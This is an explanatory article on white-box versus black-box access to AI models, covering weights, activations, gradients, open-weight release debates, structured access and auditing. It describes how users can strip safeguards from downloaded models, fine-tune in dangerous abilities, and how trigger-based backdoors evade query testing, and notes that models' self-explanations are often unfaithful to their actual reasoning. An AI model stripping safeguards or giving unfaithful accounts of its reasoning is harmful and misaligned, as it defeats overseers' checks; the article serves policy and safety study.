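# White-box deployment of AI systems: who should be able to see inside, and at what risk

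## What it means to deploy an AI system with its internals open

A white-box deployment of an AI system gives people outside the organisation that built it access to the system's inner workings as well as its answers. Most people who use AI type a question into a website and get text back, without seeing how the system produced it. Engineers call this a black box, a term from software testing, where black-box testers see only a program's behaviour and white-box testers can also read its code.

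White-box deployments include language models that anyone can download, models that run on a customer's own phone, and scoring formulas that a court or a lender publishes. This openness lets outsiders look for faults, but it can also help them copy a model, recover its training data, or remove the safeguards meant to stop it from giving harmful help.

### One prompt on its way through a language model

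Suppose someone asks a chatbot which sea the Danube flows into. The software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer multiplies its input by other numbers, combines the results and passes them to the next layer. The multipliers are the model's *weights*. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every question. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released for download in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Anyone with the weights and a fairly short program that combines them in the right order has the model.

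The intermediate results are called *activations*. Each prompt produces its own set, so a question about the Rhine produces different activations from the Danube question. Because the computer normally discards them, anyone who wants to know how the model handled a particular question has to record them while it runs.

At the top of the stack comes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. Say the answer so far reads "The Danube flows into the", and the only serious candidates for the next token are "Black", "Mediterranean" and "Baltic", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. The software turns logits *z* into probabilities *p* with a formula called softmax:

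*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

In this example, the probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The software picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. A user who can see the probabilities as well as the chosen token, "Black", also learns that "Mediterranean" was the second most likely choice and how far behind it was.

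Many current models write at length before they answer, setting out steps and checking them. This text is the *reasoning trace*, and the model produces it token by token, just as it does the answer. The developer decides whether users see it. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on a cryptography blog, explains that ChatGPT displays only a summary of its reasoning and that the server normally withholds the real trace. Programmers who connect their own software to such a model receive the raw trace in encrypted form, so they cannot read it.

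Outsiders with enough access can also change a model. The basic tool for this is the *gradient*, which measures how much a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. Suppose a lender scores applicants by taking twice their income in tens of thousands and subtracting three times their number of missed payments. One more missed payment lowers the score by three, so the gradient with respect to missed payments is −3. A neural network has such a number for every weight and every input value, and a standard algorithm called backpropagation computes them all in one sweep back through the layers. A person who has the gradient can tell immediately which small changes would push the output furthest in a chosen direction, rather than having to find them by trial and error.

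Training consists largely of using gradients. The developer shows the model an example, measures the error *L* of its output, and shifts each weight *w* a little way against its gradient:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η is a small step size. *Fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to a finished model with new examples, perhaps a hospital's discharge letters, and yields a new set of weights at a small fraction of the original cost.

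*Activation steering* changes a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. A researcher might run a model on some formal letters and some casual ones, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the casual average from the formal average. The difference is a vector, *v*, that points roughly in the direction of formality. Adding a multiple of *v* to that layer's activations *h* (*h* ← *h* + α*v*) tends to make the model's writing more formal. Setting α back to zero restores the original behaviour.

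### Levels of access

The most widely used terms for kinds of access to AI systems come from research on auditing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software security and added two of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Level | What a person can reach | What that lets the person do |
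|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run test questions; write or search for prompts that make the system fail |
| Grey-box | Some internals, most often output probabilities | All of that, and see how likely other answers were, which helps to guide a search |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the internals, through an interface that does not let the weights out | All of that, and compute gradients, read and alter activations, fine-tune |
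| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | All of that, and copy the model and run it anywhere |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, internal test results | Check how the developer built and tested the system; trace a fault to its source |

The first four rows are ordered by how much access they give to the model itself, and outside-the-box access is separate from that order. A hobbyist who downloads a model may learn nothing about its training data, and a regulator may read every internal test report without ever querying the model. Casper and colleagues drew up the scheme to argue that auditors need more than the lowest level of access.

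Later papers use the same terms but draw the boundaries differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on one's own examples as grey-box access, and as white-box access only if the user can also choose the error measure, the *L* in the formula above. Casper and colleagues place all fine-tuning above grey-box access. The raw reasoning trace is harder to classify because the model produces it as output but the developer treats it as internal. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* also includes training data in white-box access, where Casper and colleagues would call it outside-the-box.

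*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" even for a company that runs somebody else's model and holds the logs, the prompts and the records of what the system did, but none of the model's internals. Readers therefore learn little from an evaluator's statement that it had "grey-box access" until someone lists what that access included.

### What, to whom, and for how long

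These levels describe what a developer shows. Arguments about openness often conflate this with who gets to see it and whether the developer can revoke access.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed releases on a six-step scale: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) drew on that scale to call the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. The scale improves on a two-way division, but it combines what is released with who gets access, and these can vary independently. A developer might give one auditor, in a locked room, complete white-box access to a model that nobody else may use, while ChatGPT's many users can see almost nothing of its internals.

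Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends mostly on whose computers run it. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can enforce use policies, monitor use and revoke access, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement "structured access". The developer can do none of this once people run downloaded weights on their own computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) states in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can remove a released model's safeguards and that the developer cannot recall it.

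Even on a hosted system, revoking access only prevents further queries, and users keep whatever they have already recorded. The developer's control can also hinder research, because a hosted model may change while a downloaded copy stays the same. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that companies keep updating their hosted models and often replace old versions without notice, so outside researchers cannot repeat a study.

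The deployments that people call open give quite different answers to the three questions.

*Downloadable weights* are available to everyone, permanently. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, from open-source models, such as OLMo and Pythia, whose makers also publish training data and code. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between, because NVIDIA publishes much of their training data but not all of it. Open-source models are rare among prominent releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none described its data as the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The typical open model therefore comes with full white-box access but rather little outside-the-box access.

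Even when a model's internals are open to everyone, not everyone can use them. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish the release of a component from the practical means to use it, such as computing infrastructure and technical skill. For example, at two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory.

*Models stored on phones*, by contrast, are small, easy to run, and sometimes open by accident. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, because the whole model is on the phone. A company that ships such a model may not intend to publish the weights, and may encrypt the file. But the phone has to compute with the weights, so a determined owner has a much better chance of extracting them than someone who can only send queries to a distant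 server. An update can replace the model on the phone, but not a copy that somebody has already made.

*Interfaces that return probabilities, accept fine-tuning data or allow steering* usually serve paying customers or approved researchers, and the provider can switch them off. For example, OpenAI has sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5. The customer uploads examples, and the altered weights stay on OpenAI's machines. Most such services are grey-box because they offer only a few fixed functions. An interface that let researchers run any analysis they wanted without leaking the weights would be de facto white-box. In 2024, Casper and colleagues considered how to design one an unsolved problem.

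Anyone who uses the product can read its *visible reasoning*. A developer can quickly switch from showing full traces to showing summaries, but anyone can still train another model on the traces people have already saved.

*Published scoring formulas* are the oldest form. Some American courts use the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It adds up points for nine factors, such as age at arrest and earlier failures to appear, and its makers publish the points. The public can't unlearn a formula, but the institution that uses it can adopt a new one. Knowledge of the old formula then loses most of its value because that formula no longer decides anything, whereas downloaded weights keep working even after the developer releases newer models.

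### Access is not understanding

A scoring formula also differs from a language model in that a person can read it. Suppose an applicant to the lender described earlier earns 40,000 and has missed two payments, so her score is 8 − 6 = 2. If the lender requires 4, she can work out that the missed payments caused her rejection, and that with one fewer she would have scored 5 and got the loan. She still cannot tell from the formula why the lender deducts three points rather than two for each missed payment. She would need outside-the-box access to the lender's data or meeting minutes to find that out.

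Nothing comparable is possible for the Danube question. A person can download all 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1, inspect any one of them, and still have no idea why the next word was "Black". The weights have no labels, because training adjusted them all together to reduce error and nobody assigned particular weights to topics such as rivers. The difficulty comes more from the number of weights and their interactions than from secrecy. If a lender published a formula with a million interacting terms, its applicants would still understand little about its decisions.

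Researchers can partly interpret a model's internals. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's activations alone. Casper and colleagues cite probing work that gave evidence that language models represent space and time internally. If a probe recovered the Danube's location from the activations at the word "Danube", that would show that the information was present, but not that the model used it to reach its answer. Researchers have worked out in detail how some networks perform simple tasks, but in 2024 Casper and colleagues called extending such analysis to large models an open challenge.

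The reasoning trace is in plain language, but it is more text from the same process, so the developer cannot assume that it matches the computation underneath. Casper and colleagues review research which found that when people ask language models to explain their decisions, the explanations tend not to be faithful to the models' actual reasoning. A trace written before the answer may well be more informative than an explanation requested afterwards, but it calls for similar caution.

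White-box access lets people analyze a model, but what they learn depends on how good their analyses are. They can copy or fine-tune the model without understanding how it works. This difference matters when weighing the benefits of access against its risks.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In late 2026, the strongest models are closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer theirs through websites and APIs but don't release the weights. The best models with downloadable weights are some months behind.

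Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

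The figure depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. Earlier flagship releases had roughly similar lags, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a different index and found an average lag of four months over early 2026.

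In cybersecurity, open-weight models have lagged somewhat further behind closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared models on Epoch AI's index for that field. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this put it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171. They add that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

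That comparison dates from October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released. AISI has since tested Kimi on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to break into) and found it about level with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither model finished the hardest range. Going by the dates, Kimi is about five months behind, which is within the four to seven months AISI estimated in July. Through most of 2025, AISI's estimate was six to ten months.

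The measured gap between open and closed models depends as much on the choice of test as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, a problem that Reuel and colleagues discuss at length, and this may inflate the scores of open models more than those of closed ones. If so, the three-month gap in Raschka's comparison could be somewhat too short. Raschka also notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would widen the gap between the best system anyone has built and the best one that outsiders can open up.

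Outsiders who want to examine a model completely have to use an open-weight one, which will be about as capable as the closed models of a few months ago. AISI treats this lag as a warning period, because it indicates roughly when anyone will be able to download the capabilities of today's best closed models without the safeguards their developers now maintain.

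## Three views on who should see inside

In July 2026, reports that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models led many AI companies to state their views on open release publicly. Researchers had been debating the question for years and had arrived at three main positions. The first is that developers should publish the weights, so that anyone can inspect, change and run the model. The second is that developers should keep the weights on their own servers and let the public send queries. The third is a middle position, that only vetted people should have access to the internals.

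Hardly anyone gives the same answer for every model. Even prominent critics of open release accept it for models that can do little harm, so the dispute is mostly about the most capable models.

### Open the internals to everyone

When a developer keeps a model closed, outsiders learn about a flaw only if it shows up in the model's answers or the developer reports it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that published weights let researchers, auditors and journalists examine a model much more deeply. They add that wider scrutiny of earlier technologies, especially by members of the groups most harmed, revealed problems that the developers had missed. But they acknowledge that publishing weights doesn't oblige anyone to examine them, and that weights reveal little about where the training data came from or what happens to a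 model after its release.

Open models also suit research, partly because a downloaded copy stays the same and partly because a closed model's safety measures can make some studies impossible. Kapoor and colleagues mention a 2022 project that needed a model without safety filters because it simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech. Most closed models would have suppressed that speech. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

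Users also gain control over the model. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to another company. A team can fine-tune the model for a language that the original developer neglected. Users can change which requests the model accepts, which Kapoor and colleagues count as a benefit in its own right. In their view, the boundaries of acceptable behaviour matter too much for a few companies to set them alone, because people increasingly get information and communicate through these systems.

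Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute called preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Concentration is also an engineering risk, because if thousands of products depend on one model, they share its faults. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with Meltdown and Spectre, two processor vulnerabilities that were so serious because most of the world's computers used Intel or ARM-based chips. Open models are easier to customise, so products built on them may fail in more varied ways, but companies that all run the same unmodified download would still share its faults.

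Some supporters of open weights think that the closed laboratories are the main danger. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, worries most about AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. danielms argues that current open models are not capable enough to start this process and that the companies without frontier models lack the computing power. On this view, restricting open weights would not affect the most dangerous work.

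#### Kerckhoffs's principle

Supporters of openness often appeal to a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole apparatus. Only the key should need protecting, and it should be easy to change. Modern ciphers follow this rule. Their designs are public, experts spend years attacking them, and people trust the ones that survive.

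Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from a group of companies dated 24 July, makes a similar argument. It says that open-source software has shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and that AI safety may depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. It also notes that closed models are not safe by default, because attackers can breach them too.

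Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason not to rely on a safeguard that would fail as soon as somebody stole the weights. It does not imply that publishing the weights makes a weak safeguard stronger. If an enemy steals a cipher's key, its users can switch to a new one, and the old key is useless for new messages. A developer who publishes a model can't do the same, because the old weights keep working. The principle is therefore a better argument for publishing the designs of safeguards and inviting outsiders to attack them than for publishing the weights they protect.

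#### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues also object to how people usually measure the danger. It isn't enough, they argue, to show that a criminal could use an open model. The relevant quantity is *marginal risk*, the amount that the open model adds to the risk from closed models and older technology such as web search:

marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk without it

Their framework for estimating it has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. An analyst worried about scam emails would first specify the threat, such as a fraud ring that writes personal messages to pensioners. The next two steps are to estimate how much of this fraud already happens and to list the existing defences, such as spam filters and banks' checks on unusual transfers. The last three are to ask what the open model adds, how hard it would be to defend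 against the addition, and which assumptions the answer depends on. If the ring's main difficulty is moving stolen money rather than writing emails, a model that writes better emails may add very little.

Kapoor and colleagues looked at research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Where evidence existed, as for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk low. They were writing in early 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and they expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what people could already use.

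Results also depend heavily on the baseline. If analysts compare each new open model with the previous one, every release may add only a little risk while the total keeps growing. An open model with the same test scores as a closed one can still add risk if the closed model refuses to help a criminal and its developer bans the account. A comparison made on the day of release leaves out the effects of later fine-tuning, as the 2026 framework also notes.

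#### Who supports open release

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is among the best-known supporters. The July letter had 25 signatories when Constantin (2026) reported on it in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. They included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By 2 August there were 235, including OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Microsoft later put the number at more than 270. Google has also signed, but Anthropic has not.

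OpenAI's position has shifted several times. In 2019 it initially held back the larger versions of GPT-2, and in 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through a controlled interface, partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation. It later released an open model. On 22 July 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The next day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "we really believe in access" (Fortune, 2026), and the company soon signed the letter. Signing did not commit OpenAI to much, because the letter asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and pay for shared resources but does not ask signatories to publish their best models.

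Most of the capable open-weight models come from China. In July, Xi Jinping called for the country to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for security and controllability in the same speech, and concludes that China has yet to decide how to balance these with openness. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because other countries will otherwise build on Chinese ones.

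### Keep the internals closed and let people query

Three years before she spoke to MIT Technology Review, Seger was the lead author of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, one of the fullest arguments against releasing the most powerful models. The 2023 paper concluded that the risks of some future models would outweigh the benefits of openness, but it already counted the distribution of control as a real benefit, so she has not necessarily changed her mind.

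Seger and her co-authors give three main reasons for concern: highly capable models could cause extreme harm, publishing them would probably help attackers more than defenders, and developers have less risky ways to pursue the same goals. They add that release is irreversible. A developer who finds a dangerous flaw after publishing the weights can only release a better version and hope that people switch to it. Unlike most users of ordinary software, who want security updates, someone who downloaded a model for its dangerous abilities has every reason to keep the old version.

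The paper accepts that openness has generally helped defenders in ordinary software, but gives several reasons to expect the opposite with highly capable models. Attackers who have the weights can disable safeguards, fine-tune the model to add dangerous abilities, and discover weaknesses that they would have struggled to find from outside. Defenders need a lot of time and money to study a model's faults, and often cannot fix them as neatly as a programmer corrects a line of code. Even a good fix may not reach the many products that other people have built on the model.

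Hosting also lets the developer watch for misuse. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic automatically screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down the accounts responsible. Nobody runs such checks on a downloaded model unless the person using it chooses to.

In 2023, Seger and her co-authors thought existing models had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. People now disagree about whether open models are reaching it. In late September 2026, Anthropic argued that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the claim is worth checking independently, though the competition isn't evidence that it is false.

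#### Attack, defence and national security

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position in a statement published on 27 July, three days after the open letter. Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights increase competition for some uses and give customers more control. They disagree over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a vaccine programme takes years even when it goes well. The signatories have cybersecurity in mind, where the balance could be different because defenders can use the same models to find and repair vulnerabilities before an attack. Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions.

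Developers also have commercial reasons to keep models closed. Weights are expensive to train, and a rival who can download them benefits without paying for the training. Governments have begun to treat this as a security matter. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, has said that his agency regards Chinese distillation, the training of models on American models' outputs, as a form of intellectual property theft. Distillation takes work and leaves traces in a developer's records, whereas a foreign government could simply download a published American model.

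For Amodei, though, the main national security problem is the possibility that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for war or repression. He considers this a bigger problem than openness because a model that China's army trained in secret could be more dangerous than any that Chinese companies have published. He therefore puts more weight on export controls for chips and on action against large-scale distillation.

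#### What an auditor can do with queries alone

Holding closed models to account depends on outsiders being able to learn something useful from queries. Cen and Alur (2024) show in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor can do a lot with black-box access, which they consider the minimum for any meaningful audit.

They recommend treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as "this hiring tool does not discriminate", and asks how surprising the results would be if it were true. Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 pairs of job applications that are identical except that one has a typically male name and the other a typically female name. The tool treats both applications alike in 940 pairs. In the other 60, it favours the male name 42 times and the female name 18 times. If the tool had no preference, each of those 60 decisions would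 be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.3 per cent of the time. This gives the auditor good evidence of discrimination without access to the tool's weights.

Cen and Alur like this framework partly because it resembles legal procedure. The presumption works like a presumption of innocence, and the party that wants to overturn it must produce the evidence. The threshold for rejecting it determines how often a fair tool will fail the audit. Once the parties have agreed on these points, they can use statistics to work out what further access the auditor needs.

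Black-box access also has practical advantages. The results come from the system itself, so a company cannot easily claim they are about something else. The company does not have to reveal its code or data. The same test works on different kinds of system, and after the developer rebuilds the model, which makes repeated audits fairly cheap. An auditor can also test situations that have not happened yet, even before the system is in use.

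But Cen and Alur do not claim that queries are always enough. The test in the example cannot show whether the developer intended to discriminate, followed good practice or should pay compensation. For these questions, they suggest adding evidence such as output probabilities or information about related open-source models. They doubt only that auditors will often need access to everything that went into building a system.

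#### Who favours closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep their strongest models closed, regardless of what they have signed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made the sharpest recent criticism of open weights, calling them "inherently decelerationist" in a post quoted in Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that the leading closed labs wanted the government to remove their open-source competitors. Closed developers would profit from restrictions on open models, much as Nvidia profits when more companies buy chips to run models themselves.

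Amodei denies wanting such restrictions and says Anthropic has never supported a ban on open-weight models. The July statement describes open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the results should decide whether open models need special treatment. Amodei says Anthropic has held this position for years. It is closer to the cautious version of open release than many of the company's critics suggest.

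### Give the internals to vetted parties

Supporters of vetted access think that a developer can separate the useful parts of openness from the dangerous ones. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observes that a file of weights is both information and a tool. Someone who receives the file gets both, but a developer who hosts the model can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

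Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between a system and its user. The controls must prevent harmful use and stop users from bypassing them by modifying or copying the system. He compares this with laboratories that print DNA to order, which screen each order so that scientists can use the technology but people trying to make a weapon cannot.

It is much harder to get the same result by publishing only part of a system. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The release was useless without that code, but people who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. Shevlane concludes that there is no "sweet spot" at which users know enough to do only good things with a system.

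For ordinary users, this is an argument for black-box access. Shevlane proposes more access for researchers. They could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. Alternatively, approved researchers could use an interface with deeper access and promise not to share anything that would help others reproduce the model. Shevlane leaves open whether researchers could study individual neurons, or only the activity of whole layers, without learning too much about how to rebuild the system.

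#### What researchers need

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) investigated how much access different researchers need. They reviewed published papers to see which kinds of access the research had used, and interviewed AI researchers about how access affected their work. Some had given up projects because they lacked access to suitable models. This was a particular problem for those studying behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems, because they could not use a smaller open model instead. Others could run their experiments but not explain the results, because the developer had not disclosed how it built or trained the model.

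Researchers' needs varied a lot between fields. Those who tested what a model could do could often manage by querying it, though they preferred to fine-tune it for the test first. Those who studied how a model worked needed to read and alter its weights and activations. Many interviewees expected such methods to become important for judging whether models were safe, but they disagreed about how soon the methods would be reliable.

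Bucknall and Trager propose that developers build "research APIs", interfaces for trusted researchers with relevant projects. At a minimum, these would show output logits, allow fine-tuning and keep old versions available. Researchers would learn which model they were using, its size and what data it was trained on, and they could compare related models of different sizes. The aim is to give each project only the access it needs. That limits the damage a careless researcher can do, but someone has to judge in advance what a project needs, which is difficult before the researchers know what they will find.

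Demand for such access has grown as models have themselves become useful for research. *Model access for third-parties* warns of a widening gap in access between a laboratory's employees and outside safety researchers and auditors, and calls closing it a top priority. Part of the worry is that outsiders who have only weaker models cannot put large amounts of capable AI to work on safety.

#### Who chooses the examiners?

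Under these proposals, the developer decides by default who gets access. A company could then admit friendly researchers, turn away its critics, or end an arrangement after an embarrassing result. Shevlane acknowledges that people may not trust developers with this decision, especially when they are also selling the product, and that it is unclear to whom they would be accountable. Even a well-meaning company might favour the universities it already knows. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the question of how access programmes can avoid entrenching existing inequalities among AI researchers.

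The usual proposal is to take decisions about access away from the developer. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests letting a neutral third party decide which uses to permit, and says governments could require developers to let outsiders study widely used models. Shevlane imagines a central repository where an expert body would set the terms for many developers' models. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create a research access programme with an independent mediator, and that companies protect researchers from punishment for reporting problems in good faith.

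These proposals would deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, but they need an institution with enough expertise to judge research and enough independence to overrule the developer. Governments are not entirely neutral, because they also use AI and may want to keep some findings to themselves. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, therefore distinguishes three kinds of access that people tend to confuse: access for governments, for independent evaluators, and for the cybersecurity specialists who use models in defence. Letting a government inspect a model first does not give independent evaluators a chance to check it.

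Shevlane also replies to the broader complaint that structured access concentrates power. Publishing a system lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others do. If people want to govern the technology collectively, they need rules about access, which open release makes very hard to enforce. Wide availability also does not necessarily help the weak. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but they mostly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee cannot simply start using the company's surveillance software on the boss.

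This is a good answer to the claim that openness automatically spreads power, but a weaker one to the complaint about examiners. An employee who has the weights of surveillance software but cannot use it on the boss could still get an expert to check whether it treats workers fairly, without the vendor's permission.

#### Who favours vetted access

Most of the support comes from AI policy researchers and from organisations that evaluate or study models. RUSI has offered more detailed support. Smart Thinking (2026), a website that covers think tanks' work, reports that RUSI's April 2026 paper recommends shared definitions of access levels and warns against letting security concerns hinder safety evaluations. The paper covers only closed models (RUSI, 2026).

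Vetted access also appeals to people in both of the other camps. Seger and her co-authors, including Bucknall, recommended it as a safer way to get some of the benefits of open release. Mozilla asked for better access to closed models two years before it signed the July letter in defence of open weights. People who would prefer every model to be open can still want access to closed ones. Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests would also require giving someone access to run them.

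### The facts in dispute

People may still disagree about how much power companies or governments should have after they agree on the evidence. But much of the argument turns on six factual questions:

- Do auditors find more faults when they can inspect or alter a model's internals than when they can only send queries?
- How much of a model can a competitor copy from the probabilities, reasoning or other internals that its developer reveals?
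- Can people use a model's internals to recover private or copyrighted material from its training data?
- Do safeguards keep working once users can retrain a model or change its activations?
- When people know exactly how a system decides, do they change what it is supposed to measure or merely learn to get a better score?
- Can auditors examine the internals without the weights or other secrets leaking out?

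## Do auditors find more when they can look inside?

In the hiring example, an auditor found good evidence of discrimination by sending a tool pairs of job applications, without seeing the tool's weights. Casper and colleagues accept that queries can expose faults, but argue that queries miss too many. They think auditors should see a system's internals even if the public will only be able to query it. But in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

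Researchers have since tested the question by planting faults in models and counting how many of them auditors find with different tools.

### What a finite number of queries can establish

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 randomly chosen questions and every answer is acceptable. If the chatbot fails on a share *p* of such questions, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*, or 0.1 per cent here. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the chatbot fails on fewer than one in a thousand such questions. But a service that answers ten million of them a day could still fail nearly ten thousand times.

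Even this conclusion holds only if the auditor's questions resemble the ones people will ask. Attackers choose their questions deliberately, and random testing has almost no chance of finding some faults. A backdoor, for example, makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. If the trigger is five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ possibilities. Queries can reveal a failure, but Casper and colleagues conclude that no finite number of them can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions.

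The further assumptions greatly affect what an auditor can learn from queries. An auditor who knows that the lender's scoring formula is a weighted sum of income and missed payments, plus perhaps a constant, can work out the whole formula from three well-chosen queries. Without that knowledge, the auditor cannot exclude a special rule for people who have missed exactly seven payments.

Medical prediction models fall between the lender's formula and a chatbot. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient. They then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke began. OpenAI's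 GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times using only queries, and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies.

Liu and Yang also let Astra see the weights of two clean neural networks, which improved its descriptions only slightly. They reproduced 95.1 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs, compared with 94.7 per cent from queries alone. But the planted flaws were also easy to hit. Each underestimated group, for instance, contained 6 to 13 per cent of the patients, so a few dozen random queries would almost certainly have included some of its members. Random queries would be far less likely to hit a five-token trigger in a language model. The researchers could check 1,089 of the problems Astra reported, and 60 per cent did not hold up, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count.

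### What gradients, activations and fine-tuning add

Casper and colleagues think that internal access helps auditors in three main ways. The first is that *gradients* make it easier to search for failures. Suppose an auditor wants to find an image that a classifier gets wrong. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains about 150,000 numbers. Testing the effect of changing each one would take about 150,000 queries, whereas backpropagation calculates all the effects in a single backward pass. Better black-box methods need far fewer queries, but many of them still estimate indirectly a gradient that white-box access would provide directly.

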